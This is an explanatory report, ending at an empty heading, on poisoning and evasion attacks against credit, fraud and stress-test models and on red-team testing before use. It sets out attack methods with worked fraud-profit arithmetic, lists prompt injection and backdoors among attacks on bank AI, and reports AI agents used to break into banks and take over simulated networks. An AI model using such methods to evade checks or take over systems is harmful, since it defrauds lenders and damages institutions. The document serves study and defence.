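# Poisoning and evasion attacks on financial risk models, and red-team testing before they are used

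## Financial risk models and the two ways to attack them

A financial risk model turns data about a person, payment, firm or bank into an estimate of loss, fraud or default. Lenders use these models to decide who gets credit, payment companies use them to block payments on stolen cards, and supervisors use them to work out how much capital a bank needs. Someone who would gain from a wrong estimate can attack the model in two ways. Evasion means changing the inputs to a finished model so that it gives the estimate the attacker wants, as when a loan applicant overstates her income. Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels used to train or retrain a model, so that it learns errors that favour the attacker.

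Poisoning and evasion both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models rather than bugs in their software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when the model is used on new cases.

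### Four kinds of model

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory.

A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and repayment record, to estimate the chance of default. Based on the estimate, the lender approves the loan, refuses it or charges more for it. Some of the facts come from credit bureaus and some from the applicant's form, which the lender does not always check.

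A payment-fraud detector scores one transaction at a time from details such as the amount, the merchant and the account's recent history. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of attacks on credit-card fraud detectors, describes them as real-time systems, so the payment company has to act on most scores automatically. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) notes that many companies also have an investigator inspect risky transactions and decide whether they should go through.

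A money-laundering monitor raises an alert when activity across many transfers and accounts forms a suspicious pattern. The bank's compliance staff investigate the alert and, if they still suspect laundering, report the customer to the authorities. The bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported really was laundering money, so reliable labels are scarce. Some monitors consist only of fixed rules, such as an alert on every cash deposit above a set amount. These monitors have no training data to poison, but a customer can still evade such a rule by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones.

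In a supervisory stress test, an authority estimates the losses and capital each bank as a whole would have in a hypothetical severe recession. It combines figures on the bank's loans, securities and income with a scenario that the authority writes. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, supposed that unemployment would rise to 10 percent, house prices would fall by 30 percent and share prices would fall by 58 percent. Its models projected nearly $708 billion in losses across 32 large banks. They also projected that the banks' combined common equity tier 1 ratio (their best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, as a share of risk-weighted assets) would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, against a required minimum of 4.5 percent. The Federal Reserve normally uses the results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital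 on top of the minimum, but it has frozen those buffers until 2027 while it takes public comments on the models into account.

### The life of a credit-scoring model

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) built models from data on 396,030 loans made through Lending Club, a US platform that matched individual borrowers with lenders.

The data are records of past loans, with features such as the borrower's income, the ratio of debt to income and the purpose of the loan. The team first cleaned the data, for example by dropping the date of issue, which a lender would not have when deciding whether to lend, and rescaled every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1. The label records whether the loan was "fully paid" or "charged off", meaning the lender wrote the debt off as a loss. About four in five loans were fully paid.

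The team trained its models on 80 percent of the loans, adjusting each model's internal weights until its predictions matched the labels as closely as possible, and held out the other 20 percent for testing. Errors on charged-off loans counted for more in training because those loans were the minority. On the held-out loans, a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer all reached an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.90. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen charged-off one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

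To turn a risk score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the lender refuses the application. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the results. Cartella and colleagues trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, of which 300 were bad risks. Before they tuned the threshold, the model caught 38.1 percent of the bad risks in their validation data. With a threshold of 0.192 it caught 95.2 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 75.7 to 60.0 percent, and more than half of the applicants it marked for refusal were good risks.

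After that, the model goes into use. An applicant fills in a form, the lender's software converts the form and the bureau record into features, and the model returns a score above or below the threshold. Evasion attacks happen during this process, before the model returns the score.

The outcome arrives much later. Lending Club loans ran for 36 or 60 months, so a final label can take five years. Once enough outcomes have come in, the lender adds them to the data and retrains the model, a cycle called the retraining loop. An attacker can poison the original training set or the data used in any later retraining. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that reusing past outputs as new inputs can make a small manipulation last.

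The retraining loop can also turn evasion into poisoning. If a fraudulent payment gets past a detector and the cardholder never disputes it, the payment enters the next training set labelled "legitimate", and the next detector learns from it. Credit scoring has a further gap. A lender's new repayment data cover only applicants it approved under the old model, so it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

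### The two attacks in symbols

Write x for the list of features that describes one case, s(x) for the model's score and τ for the threshold. The model's answer f(x) is 1 (refuse the loan, or flag the payment) when s(x) is greater than τ, and 0 (approve) otherwise. An attacker whose true features give f(x) = 1 looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) = 0, where d belongs to A(x).

A(x) is the set of changes allowed to this attacker, and the realism of an experiment depends mostly on how its designers define this set. The attacker can alter only features within their control, such as stated income or the amount of a transfer. The new values must be possible, so a yes-or-no field cannot become 0.4. If a human may look at the case, the change should also avoid the fields that investigators usually check. Cartella and colleagues imposed all of these conditions on their German loan model, and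 they ruled out any change to the applicant's age or credit history. In one of their successful attacks, the change d altered only one field, the status of the applicant's checking account. The score dropped from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192, so the model approved the application instead of refusing it.

Poisoning leaves x alone and works on f. Let D be the honest training set and T the training procedure, so that f = T(D). The attacker chooses an altered set D′ so as to

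maximise G(T(D′)), where D′ belongs to R(D).

R(D) contains the training sets the attacker can produce, such as D with fifty invented records added or with some labels flipped. G measures what the attacker gains from the resulting model. If the attacker wants one particular application x* approved, G equals 1 when the newly trained model gives f(x*) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

This is difficult because T is itself a search for the model with the smallest error on its training data. The attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another, which Vassilev and colleagues call a bilevel problem. Solving it may require white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its training data. Plain label flipping requires far less knowledge, but using it to ruin the whole model may require corrupting a large share of the data. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the model's answer only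 when a chosen trigger appears. It combines the two formulas, since the attacker plants the rule through D′ and later activates it through d.

### Why held-out accuracy says little about either attack

Held-out accuracy estimates how often f(x) equals the true label y for cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Resistance to evasion is much stricter, because it requires f(x + d) = y for every allowed change d. A model can have high held-out accuracy and still be open to evasion on every case that matters, since the attacker needs only one d that works in each case.

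The German loan model caught 82 of the bad risks in the test data, or 91 percent of them. Cartella and colleagues then ran three attack algorithms against it, and each found an allowed change to every one of the 82 that produced an approval. The algorithms could consult the model at every step, which most real attackers cannot do. In a harder trial, the team used a surrogate model, their own imitation of the target, to prepare 44 altered frauds and sent them to a fraud detector in live use. Six passed without a human check. The success rate was far lower than in the first trial, but this method needs no knowledge of how the target model is built. It does assume that the attacker has the training data.

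Niewzwaag and colleagues found a milder effect on the Lending Club loans. Their attacks could alter only six features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan purpose, and AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. How far a model's AUC falls depends partly on how much its score relies on changeable features, which the original AUC does not show.

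Ordinary testing assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones, and Niewzwaag and colleagues warn that validation based on this assumption may miss deliberate manipulation. The Lending Club borrowers in the held-out data applied before these models existed, so although some may have misstated their income, none did so to beat these particular models. Fraud data are a partial exception because they record people who were trying to beat a detector, though an earlier one.

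Poisoning may also corrupt the held-out data. If the builders take their test cases from a poisoned pool, the test set contains the same false labels as the training set, and a model that has learned the attacker's error is scored as correct for repeating it. A clean test set helps, but it can still miss an attack aimed at a handful of cases. For example, a fifth of the Lending Club data is about 79,000 loans. If poisoning made the model wrong on fifty loans it would otherwise have got right, accuracy would drop by 0.06 of a percentage point, whereas the three unattacked models differed from one another by up to 0.4. Crude poisoning is easier to spot because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy and AUC.

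### Validation, red-team exercises and supervisory models

Model validation, usually done before a model is first used, checks whether the model is sound and performs as expected. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, reviewers examine the model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes, for example by back-testing.

A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, carried out by people who act as its attackers would. The red team looks for an application or training record that makes the model wrong, whereas a validator measures how often the model is right about ordinary applicants.

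A supervisory model is a risk model that a financial authority runs, or relies on, to judge the firms it oversees. It differs from a bank's own model in who supplies the data. A lender can check an applicant's form against a bureau record and its own account history, and the applicant controls only a few of the fields. In a stress test, the bank being examined reports on itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) takes the starting capital ratios for its test from form FR Y-9C, which the banks fill in. A bank can also change the facts it reports by buying or selling assets before the reporting date. If an authority estimates its models from years of such reports, the supervised banks also supply the training data, although each bank contributes only part of it.

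Banks are also likely to know more about the model than a loan applicant does. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to invite public comment every year on its stress-test models and scenarios, and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

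## Who can attack a risk model, with what access and at what cost

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence has to withstand. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know about the target, which parts of it they can access, how much they can spend and which changes are possible at all. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out that a bank that underestimates its attackers leaves its detector open to them. If it overestimates them, it gives up accuracy for protection it does not need, so the detector raises more false alarms or misses more ordinary fraud.

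### The parts of a threat model

Much of the vocabulary comes from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST (2025) published the latest edition in March. The taxonomy covers the stage of an attack and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker can target a model's availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack stops other people from using the model, for instance by setting off so many false fraud alarms that the bank has to switch the detector off. An integrity attack makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. People who attack risk models mostly want a particular wrong answer, such as an approval, so they attack integrity. They may begin with a privacy attack, because even a rough copy of the model gives them something to practise on.

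A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a model against the worst case. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the model's outputs, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the model uses and have data similar to its training data. This case matters in finance because software there turns raw records into features before they reach the model.

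Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Lunghi and colleagues describe a banking experiment by Michele Carminati and others in which even the "black-box" attacker knew the past payments on each stolen card and had a dataset similar to the bank's. A thief with only a list of card numbers would know far less. A "black-box" success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker had at the start.

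NIST lists several attacker capabilities, including control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the cases given to the finished model. The others are the ability to query the model and the "label limit", which concerns whether attackers can also choose the labels on the training records they supply. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that need control over both the training data and the cases given to the finished model.

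This scheme has no separate category for money. In research on images, an attacker's "budget" usually means how much they may alter each picture, but a fraudster's budget is how many stolen cards they can afford and how many hours they can put in. The sets A(x) and R(D) in the formulas above define the limits of what an attacker can do.

### Seventeen attacks over a model's life

Zeng and colleagues apply similar ideas to finance specifically. They sort 17 attack subtypes by the stage at which the attacker gets in.

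| Stage | Class of attack | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning | False labels; altered features; inserted records |
| Training and updating | Model poisoning | Corrupt updates to the whole model; corrupt updates to selected parameters; backdoor triggers |
| Deployment | Attacks on the decision boundary | Direct edits to inputs; single-step attacks; optimised attacks; attacks prepared on a surrogate |
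| Operation and monitoring | Prompt injection | Hidden characters; altered words; inserted instructions; instructions hidden in material that an AI agent retrieves |
| Operation and monitoring | Deepfakes in identity checks | Synthetic identities; face swaps; media built to defeat fake-detection software |

Model poisoning arises mostly in federated learning, in which several banks train one model together without pooling their customers' data. Each bank computes an update from its own records and sends only the update to a central server. The server has no access to the records behind an update, so a dishonest bank can send a corrupt update.

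The seven subtypes in the operation stage do not act on a risk model directly. Prompt injection targets language models, which some banks use for compliance work or customer advice. Deepfakes target the identity check on new customers, but they still matter for risk models because a fraud ring that gets a synthetic person past that check gains a new account from which to attack the fraud detector.

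The survey is more useful for identifying where attacks could enter than for estimating how often they do. Only three of the eight data-poisoning studies it describes in detail used financial data (stock and futures prices, insurance claims and natural-gas prices). The others used images, text, artificial data points or records of cloud-service use, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the methods would also apply to finance. They acknowledge that proprietary data make financial results hard to reproduce, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

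### Six attackers and what they can touch

The table below applies the NIST capabilities to six attackers at a typical institution. Actual access varies with how well the institution separates duties and protects its systems.

| Attacker | Usual goal | Can touch | Cannot normally touch | Usual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Approval or a lower rate | Stated income and loan purpose; debts paid off just before applying; own later repayments | Credit history already on file; other people's records; the model | Black-box |
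| Organised fraud ring | Payments or loans that get through | Amount, time and merchant of each payment; many cards or accounts at once; a small share of future training data | The real cardholder's past behaviour; investigators' decisions; the model | Black-box, or grey-box with bought or stolen data |
| Employee | A bribe, a bonus or a sales target | Depending on the job: application data, labels, thresholds, training data or code | Systems outside their access rights; changes that need a colleague's approval | Grey-box to white-box |
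| Data or model vendor | Commercial advantage, or the aims of someone who has hacked the vendor | Supplied data, labels, parameters and software | The bank's own records and thresholds, unless the bank shares them | White-box for the part it supplies |
| Supervised bank | A lower capital requirement | Its own reports; the assets it holds on the reporting date; its share of the training data | Other banks' reports; the scenario; the authority's code | Grey-box, from published documents and past results |
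| Hostile state | Disruption, espionage or strategic advantage | Anything it can reach by hacking or by recruiting one of the others | Systems it fails to penetrate | Black-box at first, white-box after a successful break-in |

The applicant has the fewest chances to test an attack, since a lender normally gives one answer per application. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, at least on request, which reveals a little about the model.

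A fraud ring can test a fraud detector by trial and error. In the brute-force version that Lunghi and colleagues describe, the ring compromises a number of cards, makes payments with them and learns from which payments pass. The bank blocks some of the cards along the way, but a ring with enough cards might get past a detector that is not state of the art. In Carminati's experiment, the attacker could freely choose only the time and amount of a payment.

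Researchers disagree about whether a fraud ring could insert enough records into the training data to affect a model. Zeng and colleagues rank inserted records as the most serious form of data poisoning, partly because a small number can be enough. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, think that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough payments to affect a detector, given how many payments the system handles each day. The evidence that small numbers are enough comes largely from image models and artificial data, so the doubt Lunghi and colleagues express seems reasonable for card payments, at least where the aim is to degrade the whole model. They concede that a bank that retrains often may give recent data disproportionate weight, in which case a ring would need fewer payments.

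An employee may be able to label training data directly. An investigator who closes an alert as "legitimate" labels that payment for the next training set, and needs no knowledge of machine learning to do so. Vendors can alter a component before the bank receives it. NIST expects this risk to grow as organisations build on models that others have trained, and notes that control over source code can be enough to plant a backdoor, particularly when a company outsources training.

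The supervised bank has access that is both legal and compulsory, because the authority requires it to send in data.

State attackers have different motives from the other attackers. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists espionage, disruption and strategic advantage as the aims of state attackers, and financial gain as the aim of organised criminals. It also describes a black market in stolen credentials, unpublished software flaws and ready-made hacking tools. An attacker can use this market to move from one row of the table to another, for example when a fraud ring buys an employee's password.

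### How finance differs from image recognition

Many of the best-known attack methods come from research on images, where the attacker can change every pixel. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so the attacker can calculate which way to adjust each one and keep the changes too small for a person to notice. A loan application or a payment has far fewer fields, and the attacker controls only some of them.

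Many features in a fraud detector also summarise past behaviour, and an attacker can shift these only by adding new transactions. Suppose a cardholder made six payments averaging $40 in the past week, and the detector flags any payment that raises the average above $50. A thief who charges $400 pushes the average to about $91. To keep it at $50, the thief can charge at most $110, because (6 × 40 + 110) / 7 = 50. This is easy to work out for one feature, but a real detector may use dozens of such summaries over different periods, and a payment that makes one look normal can make another look suspicious. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the transactions needed to reproduce a standard evasion attack are in general extremely hard to find, and may not exist.

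Outsiders also cannot see some of the features a model uses. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of frauds at a payment terminal in recent days, which neither customers nor fraudsters usually know.

Fraud labels also take longer to establish than image labels. Anyone can see that a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign, but the institution relies on disputes and investigations to decide whether a payment was fraudulent. This delay hurts the attacker as well as the bank. An investigator may still block the card the day after a payment passes, so the attacker cannot be sure that the change worked. The bank may also retrain the detector, which makes a surrogate built from last month's outputs less accurate.

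Finally, each attempt costs more than it does against an image model, which a researcher can query thousands of times for almost nothing. A fraudster uses up a stolen card and has to stay under the bank's limits on how often a card can be used. Lunghi and colleagues consider an attacker with unlimited cards. This attacker could use each card once, so it would not matter if the card was blocked later, and could finish before the detector changed. They leave open how many cards a realistic attack would take.

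### When an attack pays

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain if it does and c the cost of making it. An attacker who wants money should make the attempt only if

p × G > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen card costs $30 and a payment that gets through brings in $400. In the live trial by Cartella and colleagues, 6 of 44 altered frauds passed, or 13.6 percent. At that rate, the expected gain is about $54.50 per card, which leaves a profit of about $24.50 after paying for the card.

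The bank can make this attack unprofitable even with an imperfect detector. At these prices the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 7.5 percent, so the ring would lose $10 per card if the detector let through one altered fraud in twenty. The bank could also keep its current detector and limit the size of payments it approves without a further check. At a success rate of 13.6 percent, any limit below $220 would make the attack lose money.

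Preparation adds a fixed cost F, such as the work of building a surrogate or the price of stolen training data. Over n attempts the condition becomes

n × (p × G − c) > F.

If preparation costs $5,000, the ring needs at least 204 cards to make a profit. That favours large, organised attackers and gives the bank time to notice them.

A loan applicant spends almost nothing on an attempt but uses their own name, so the cost lies in the chance q of being caught and the loss L that follows:

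p × G > c + q × L.

If overstating income raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and approval is worth $2,000 to the applicant, the expected gain is $600. If the lender verifies one application in ten and detection costs the applicant $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so lying is profitable. Verifying one in eight raises the expected loss to $625, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. The cost of detection matters less to a fraud ring, since its cards are in other people's names.

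Published attack success rates are not the same as p, because a real attacker may have less knowledge or fewer attempts than the researchers had. Real attackers also have to estimate p from their own failures, each of which costs c. The condition is little help in predicting whether a hostile state will attack, since such a state may accept a financial loss in return for disruption.

### The record of real attacks

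Records of financial crime are a poor source of information on attacks against models. A lie counts as evasion in this report only if the offender chose it for its effect on the model's output, and a court rarely needs to establish that. A borrower who lies about income tells the same lie whether a clerk or a neural network assesses the form, so a prosecutor can usually prove the case without mentioning a model.

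Banks also have reasons not to disclose attacks. Lunghi and colleagues found few studies of adversarial attacks on fraud detectors, and say confidentiality is a significant obstacle to sharing results in the field. They write in general terms that real fraudsters use more sophisticated methods than brute-force trials and sometimes succeed. The shortage of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the victim may not have noticed the attack or may not have reported it.

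NIST reports that attackers or researchers have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, but its prominent examples involve image systems, such as cars that swerved into the oncoming lane, stop signs that were misread and glasses that caused people to be misidentified. For finance, it cites research papers. The live trial by Cartella and colleagues is stronger evidence about risk models than these, though it was a test by researchers rather than a criminal attack.

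Demonstrations by security companies belong in a separate category. FS-ISAC, an industry body through which financial firms share information on threats, includes an attack by malware called BlackMamba in its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024). BlackMamba rewrites its own code to escape detection. HYAS Labs, the research arm of a security company, built it as a proof of concept. It shows that such a program can be made, but it is not a record of a crime, and it targets anti-malware software rather than a risk model.

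A more recent case is a break-in to the systems of South Korean banks. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). This is the company's attribution, not a court finding. The article does not mention any manipulation of credit or fraud scores.

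### AI agents and the cost of an attack

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as searching a network for weaknesses, with little or no human help. Authorities warned about such systems several times in 2026. In June, five intelligence agencies warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026).

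In the same month, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". It then issued a public warning on 7 July, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its fuller report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), says that AI agents can carry out an attack as part of a pipeline without human intervention, but that data on real-world use are limited.

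Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, sent a similar warning to the G20 governments. He cited the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. A 2026 IMF note describes the main danger as AI making the search for software flaws faster and broader, more than new types of attack. Anand and colleagues report, citing unnamed sources, that by October three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

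In a bulletin that gives their own views and not those of the BIS, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack, from first entry to final goal, uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In July 2026 that many tokens cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest ones. These figures are for a single attempt, which may fail. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in some of their ten attempts.

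All of these warnings are about breaking into computer systems, not fooling a risk model with a well-chosen application or payment. But a break-in can help an attacker fool the model if it gives them a copy of the model or its training data. With a fixed cost of $5,000, the fraud ring in the example needed 204 cards to profit. If the same preparation cost $50, it would need three. A copied model could also raise p, since Cartella and colleagues' algorithms succeeded in every case when they could consult the German loan model at each step. However, a cheap agent may well fail more often than an expensive one, and it wouldn't reduce the price of stolen cards or speed up investigators' decisions.

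AI agents may also change the normal behaviour that a fraud detector has to distinguish from fraud. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted AI agents were accessing US bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were racing to contain the risks. Such agents may be working for customers, and if many customers use them, a detector that treats fast, machine-like activity as a sign of fraud will raise more false alarms. A bank that relaxes the detector to avoid those alarms also makes it easier for an attacker's agent to pass as a customer's.

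## Evasion: changing the inputs to get a better score

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of default is under 10 percent, and estimates that chance with a logistic regression on three features:

z = −2.3 + 3.0 × (card utilisation) + 1.0 × (recent applications) − 0.03 × (income in thousands of dollars)

Card utilisation is the share of a credit-card limit that the applicant is using, and recent applications are other requests for credit in the past few months. The score z is the log-odds of default, so the predicted probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The coefficients are illustrative.

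One applicant uses 60 percent of her card limit, has made one other application and earns $50,000. Her log-odds are −2.3 + 1.8 + 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.0, a default probability of 27 percent, so the lender refuses her. A probability of 10 percent corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, so she needs to lower hers by 1.2. She can do this by cutting utilisation from 0.6 to 0.2 (3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2) or by stating an income of $90,000 (0.03 × 40 = 1.2). Either change alone brings her default probability to just under 10 percent.

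### Improvement, gaming and fraud

Suppose her card limit is $10,000, so that she owes $6,000. She could then reach the same score in at least three ways.

| What she does | What the model sees | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $4,000 off the card from her earnings | Utilisation of 0.2 | Just under 10% | Lower than before, perhaps close to 10% |
| Gets the card limit raised to $30,000 | Utilisation of 0.2 | Just under 10% | Still about 27% |
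| States an income of $90,000 | Income of 90 | Just under 10% | Still about 27% |

The model gives the same output each time because it uses only the features, but the lender's expected loss depends on the actual risk of default. If a default costs the lender 60 percent of a $10,000 loan, the expected loss is about $1,600 at a 27 percent risk and $600 at 10 percent.

Paying off the debt is a real improvement, because the record is true and she is more likely to repay, but her risk may not fall all the way to 10 percent. The coefficient of 3.0 describes how heavy card users in the past data differed from light ones, not the effect of one person paying down a card. Emptying her savings to pay the debt would leave her with less to live on if she lost her job.

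Raising the limit is lawful gaming. Her utilisation really is 0.2, but she owes as much as before. She could get the same result by borrowing $4,000 from a relative to pay down the card the day before the card company reports her balance, then repaying the relative a week later. Stating a false income is fraud. Gaming and fraud cost this lender the same amount, but the lender can catch a false income by asking for a payslip. Checking the card limit would only confirm that the record is correct.

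Some attempts to game the model are self-defeating. If she applies for a new card to raise her total limit, the application adds 1.0 to her log-odds, so even a utilisation of zero leaves her predicted risk at 14 percent. Combining small changes works better. If she waits until her earlier application drops off the record, her predicted risk falls to 12 percent, and a stated income of $57,000 is then enough. A lender is less likely to question an overstatement of $7,000 than one of $40,000.

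### Gradient steps: FGSM and PGD

With three features, the applicant can work this out by hand. With a neural network and a hundred features, an attacker needs a procedure. The simplest ones use the gradient, a list of slopes that gives the change in the model's error for a small increase in each feature. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

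Here θ is the model's weights, y is the true label and J is the model's error on that label. For an applicant who will default, a larger error means the model predicts a lower probability of default. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε.

To apply this to the example, we put the features on a common scale, with utilisation from 0 to 1, applications from 0 to 10 and income from 0 to $200,000. A step of ε = 0.1 takes utilisation to 0.5, applications to 0 and income to $70,000. The log-odds fall to −2.9 and the predicted risk to 5 percent. A step of 0.063 would have been just enough, but it would have reduced her credit applications to 0.37. The formula does not require whole numbers or exclude features she cannot change.

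Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the slopes after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The projection Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its starting value. Recalculating the slopes at each step helps against a neural network, whose slopes change as the inputs change. In a logistic regression each slope keeps the same sign, so PGD ends up where FGSM does. The results of Niewzwaag and colleagues fit this. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.862 under both attacks, and their neural network had an AUC of 0.873 under FGSM and 0.872 under PGD.

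Of the other two attacks, DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves a case across the model's decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some features to their highest or lowest value and needs no gradient.

The attacks lowered the team's AUC figures only mildly, but they had a larger effect at the threshold a lender uses to make decisions. On unaltered data, the transformer caught 75.9 percent of the loans that later defaulted. It caught 65.6 percent under FGSM and only 50.5 percent under DeepFool. The neural network's rate fell from 77.3 percent to 75.1 percent under DeepFool and to 69.8 percent under FGSM. A lender that tested its model with only one of these attacks could therefore misjudge how exposed it was.

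The size of ε is hard to interpret in this study. A value of 0.1 means a change of a tenth of each feature's range. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, so a tenth of that range would mean misstating income by about $870,000, when the median income was $64,000. The team removed implausible values before rescaling, so the true figure may be much smaller, but it is hard to tell from a limit in rescaled units how much an applicant could misstate without being caught.

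In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network with FGSM and ten-step PGD with ε = 0.05. Baviskar presents the method as suitable for credit and fraud models but reports results only for credit. Under PGD, AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3 to 74.3 percent. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates rose from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

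The paper also reports that the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5 percent under attack. But the attack was untargeted, so it tried to cause any error, including making good borrowers look bad, which real applicants have no reason to do. If the expected loss is calculated from the model's own default probabilities, as Baviskar's formula implies, applicants who changed their inputs to get approved would lower it while the lender's actual losses rose.

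### Searching within the rules

A lender's software may reject an impossible record before the model scores it, so a realistic attack has to satisfy the rules that real records obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, wrote such rules for Lending Club loans. The rules set out which features the attacker can change, the range and type of each feature, and ten relations between features. One relation is that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. The team turned each relation into a penalty, such as

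penalty = max(0, open accounts − total accounts),

which is zero for a valid record and grows as the record breaks the rule. The attack then looks for changes that raise the model's error while keeping the penalties low. It tries two cheap gradient methods first and passes the failures to a genetic algorithm. This starts from a population of 200 candidate records and, over 100 generations, favours those that fool the model, obey the rules and stay close to the original.

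The team tested three neural networks with almost the same AUC, between 0.714 and 0.719. Before the attack, the networks refused 67 to 71 percent of the loans they should have refused. Afterwards, they refused 0.1, 6.6 and 13.5 percent. The attack was white-box and had access to all the training data, so these results are a worst case.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *FraudBench* that checking whether altered records are valid only after an attack can make a model look much safer than it is. The amount, interest rate and term of a Lending Club loan determine its monthly instalment, which is $398.57 for $12,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month. An ordinary gradient attack changes the instalment independently of those fields and so produces a loan that cannot exist. When the team ran such an attack on a neural network and discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful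 changes remained. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, it produced 2,071. Barring the attack from changing fields that a borrower cannot edit raised the number to 2,832, because it no longer made records invalid by breaking rules in those fields.

That is more than a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. However, the count covers every changed answer, including approvals that became refusals, so it is not the number of bad loans approved.

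On a set of online payments, limiting the editable fields had the opposite effect. Keeping the categories valid (a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard) raised the number of successful changes from 0 to 94, but restricting the attacker to fields that a fraudster controls cut it to about 4. According to *FraudBench*, the results differ because the Lending Club model relied heavily on features that borrowers can change, while the payment model relied more on features that only the institution can set. A lender can check which kind of feature its own model relies on before running any attack.

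Neither of these studies puts a price on the changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) replaces the distance ε with a budget in money. The attacker pays c(x, x′) to change record x into x′, gains g(x) if the new record passes, and goes ahead only if the profit g(x) − c(x, x′) is large enough. At each step, the search makes the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. In the credit example, if a forged payslip costs $200 and a higher card limit takes one phone call, the search would raise the card limit first.

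The team tested this on about 600,000 online payments, assuming a fraudster could change the card type, the email domain and the device. The attack's average success rate across three kinds of model was 45 percent of payments with a budget of $10, 57 percent with $30 and 68 percent with no limit. Almost every attack on a neural network could succeed, at an average profit of about $125. Logistic regression was much harder to evade, but its accuracy was only 62 percent.

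These profits depend on the team's own estimates of what each change costs. They also leave out the effort of finding the right change, which can take thousands of queries to the model for a single record, far more than a fraudster or a loan applicant could make.

### Practising on a surrogate

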